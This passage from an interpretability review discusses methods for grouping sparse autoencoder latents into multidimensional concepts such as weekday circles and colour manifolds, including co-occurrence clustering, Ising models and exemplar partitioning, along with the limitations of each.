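Anyone who looks through thousands of plots will probably find a few striking shapes, so the checks matter. Engels and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with two known circles, and it recovered both almost exactly. They also varied the similarity threshold for Mistral. The weekday group appeared over a fairly wide middle range, while lower thresholds merged all the latents into one group and higher ones put each latent in its own group.

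Two scores measure whether a group's points represent a single two-dimensional concept or can be split into simpler ones. The first is low if some rotation of the axes splits the points into two independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude. The second is high if many of the points lie close to a single line, which suggests a mixture of simpler concepts that don't occur together. The weekday group ranked 9th of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on a combination of the two scores.

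The strongest evidence comes from interventions on questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues replaced the position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. In layer 8 of Mistral, the plane from the grouped latents put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.01 logits. A plane fitted directly to the prompts did slightly better, at 2.58. When Engels and colleagues reused both planes in layer 6, the plane from the latents gave a lead of 2.32 logits and the fitted plane gave none.

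These results show that the circle carries information about the day, but not that the model adds days by moving around it. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months in a different way, and GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 groups in Mistral and found no clear examples besides days and months. They couldn't tell whether such concepts are rare or their method misses them.

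### Groups the size of a topic

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the latents of a dictionary by co-activation. They used a dictionary with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ran 50,000 documents through the model. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens.

They tried five ways of turning these counts into similarities, and the phi coefficient worked best. It is a correlation equal to a pair's z-score divided by √N. Spectral clustering into two groups separated latents for code and mathematics from latents for English text. With three groups, the English latents split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another mainly for scientific papers.

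Li and colleagues then tested whether latents in the same co-occurrence group also point in similar directions. They grouped the latents a second time by cosine similarity and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the labels of the cosine-similarity groups. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction. It performed 74 standard deviations better than when they replaced the latents' directions with random ones.

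Like the z-scores for neurons, these numbers measure how certain the relation is, not how strong it is. The groups are also far too large to be concepts, since 16,000 latents split into three groups average more than 5,000 per group. A block of 256 tokens is long enough to contain both the word "theorem" and a LaTeX command, so the method mostly finds latents that share a topic. It would be interesting to repeat the analysis on an untrained network, where latents for single words would also co-occur, because words used in code appear together whatever the network has learned.

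### Curves in pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied a wider range of concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages and years. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for each of these lie roughly on a line, a curve or a curved surface. They describe three ways in which a dictionary could represent such a shape:

- Capture: a few latents span the space that contains the shape, and the same ones are active at every point on it. A circle needs two, if the dictionary's constant vector shifts it so that neither activation has to be negative.
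- Shattering: different latents cover different stretches, with almost no overlap.
- Dilution: many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small set is enough for the whole shape.

To find out which of these happens, they rebuilt each shape using only the latents whose directions best fitted it, adding one at a time. If the dictionary has captured a circle, two latents should explain nearly all of the variance. They tested five dictionary designs, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. On average, the explained variance kept rising well past the number of dimensions the shape occupied, so the dictionaries were in the diluted regime.

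Individual latents are misleading in this regime. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade. Someone who saw only a latent for years ending in 7 would have little reason to think that the model arranges years along a curve. Increasing that latent's activation would also push the model's activation off the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering with single latents often works badly.

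The researchers used labelled data to pick three latents for days and three for colours. Projecting the model's activations onto the space each group spans reproduced the original geometry well, while using only the latents' own activations reproduced it less faithfully. A group therefore identifies the relevant subspace, but some of the information about position comes from the original activations.

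It isn't clear that every point on such a curve means something. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's activation around the weekday circle at a constant speed in layer 2. Later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute, while a movement of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. This suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday don't represent late Monday evening.

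A dictionary with one latent per weekday might lose little more than the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a discrete concept. Colours or temperatures may well behave differently, and treating each latent as a separate concept could lose more information about them.

### Latents that seldom meet

Co-activation is poorly suited to finding the latents that make up a curve. A token can hardly be both "Monday" and "Thursday", so latents for the two days will almost never be active together, and a graph based on co-activation will not link them.

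One could look for pairs of latents that coincide less often than chance, but this takes a lot of text. Suppose two latents are each active on 1,000 tokens out of a million. By chance, they would coincide about once. If they never do, the z-score is about −1, which is too weak to show that they exclude each other. If they still never coincided, it would take about 64 million tokens to reach −8. Many unrelated latents also exclude each other, such as one for HTML tags and one for Korean verbs, and a TopK dictionary adds to this by allowing only k latents to be active on each token.

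If neighbouring latents overlap, the graph contains a chain around the curve, but the partition may cut it. For example, if ten latents lie on a circle and each is linked only to its two neighbours, with weight w, the Constant Potts Model keeps all ten together only if the resolution is below 0.08w. This is because splitting the circle into two halves loses two links, with total weight 2w, but avoids the resolution penalty on 25 pairs. Counting co-activations over longer blocks of text would link Monday to Thursday directly, but it would also link them to everything else that appears in a calendar.

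Bhalla and colleagues tried to solve this with an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It describes the probability of a pattern of active and inactive latents as

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where s_i is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and the first sum runs over all pairs. The h terms account for how often each latent is active. J_ij measures the link between two latents that remains after accounting for all the others. If two latents coincide only because both are active in mathematical text, a latent for mathematics can explain the coincidence, and J_ij should be close to zero. The researchers then partitioned the latents by the size of J_ij and ignored its sign, so two latents that strongly exclude each other count as linked.

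On one dictionary for Llama, this method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which Bhalla and colleagues already knew about, and a new one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. But in a test on nine hand-picked latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, a simpler measure separated the concepts about as well: conditional co-activation, or how often one latent is active when another is. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate them. Nine latents are too few to settle which measure is best, and Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) instead uses dictionaries with latents arranged in blocks to represent curved visual concepts.

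### Clustering the activation vectors

All of this assumes that an activation is a sum of directions. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, drops that assumption and sorts the activation vectors themselves into regions:

1. Subtract a typical activation from each vector and scale the result to length 1.
2. Choose a distance threshold, such as one that only 1% of sampled pairs of vectors fall below.
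3. Go through the vectors in order. If one lies within the threshold of an existing exemplar, it joins the nearest exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar.
4. Stop when a whole batch of text produces no new exemplars.

The exemplars are real activations and never move. Rumbelow found that when each region is instead centered on the running average of its members, a few regions often grow until they contain most of the data.

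Building one set of 5,796 regions for Gemma-2-2B took 3.6 million tokens, compared with 4 billion for a public dictionary. The regions also did well at detecting 500 named concepts in text on AxBench. The best region for each concept, chosen using labelled examples, had an average AUC of 0.937, against 0.911 for the best latent chosen the same way. However, a classifier that only looked at which words a text contained scored 0.931, so the benchmark is fairly easy. The test also scored each text by its similarity to the region's average vector, not by whether its tokens fell inside the region, so in effect it used the regions as a source of good directions.

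Using only the regions loses more. On a different set of classification tasks, a classifier given the share of a text's tokens in each of 20,295 regions was right about 87% of the time, compared with 96% for one given the activations.

The main weakness appears when an input contains several concepts. Suppose a sentence is in French or English and contains a word for red or blue, and that its activation is 3 or −3 along a colour axis and 1 or −1 along a language axis. The activations for two red words in different languages are then 0.2 apart, measured as 1 minus the cosine, while those for two French words of different colours are 1.8 apart. A threshold of 1 gives one region for red and one for blue, and a threshold below 0.2 gives four regions, one for each combination, but no threshold gives one region for all French sentences.

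Rumbelow saw the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B with prompts that contained two colours, one in brackets and one at the end. A coarse partition sorted the prompts by the final colour, and a finer one sorted them by the pair. No region grouped prompts by the bracketed colour alone. In the coarse partition, the second-nearest region was always the one for the bracketed colour, but being near two regions is not the same as being a sum of two concepts.

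Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for dictionaries whose units are points instead of directions. If two concepts occupy perpendicular spaces and the second is never zero, points that closely cover the combined activations must all lie some distance from the first concept's own curve. The result should also apply to exemplars, because each is a complete activation that includes whatever else was present.

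### Errors that survive grouping

Grouping latents helps most when the dictionary captures the right information but spreads it over too many latents, as with splitting and tiling. Grouping may also make the results depend less on the random seed and the dictionary's design. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents matched poorly between dictionaries, but that the relationships among points on a given curve matched closely. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' suggestion that unstable latents often cover the same plane at different angles.

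Absorption is harder to repair. In the example with animals and dogs, a group with both latents would be active on every animal. But the two latents are never active together, so grouping by positive co-activation would not join them. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so grouping by direction might work better. Even then, a latent for the word "short" could belong both with words that start with S and with words about size, and in an ordinary partition each latent is in only one group.

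Grouping doesn't fix other errors in the dictionary. If the dictionary never learned a concept, or left it in the reconstruction error, no grouping of the latents can recover it. Grouping also can't split a latent for blue squares into separate latents for blue and for squares, although a method with overlapping groups could put it in one group for blue and another for squares. A latent that responds to nine different first letters will make any group that contains it less specific.

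A group of latents needs the same kind of causal test as a group of neurons. Li and colleagues compared their groups only with the latents' directions. Bhalla and colleagues changed the model's activations, but along principal components of the original curves, which tests the curves rather than the groups. Engels and colleagues tested a plane that came from a group of latents, and changing the day in that plane changed the model's answer.
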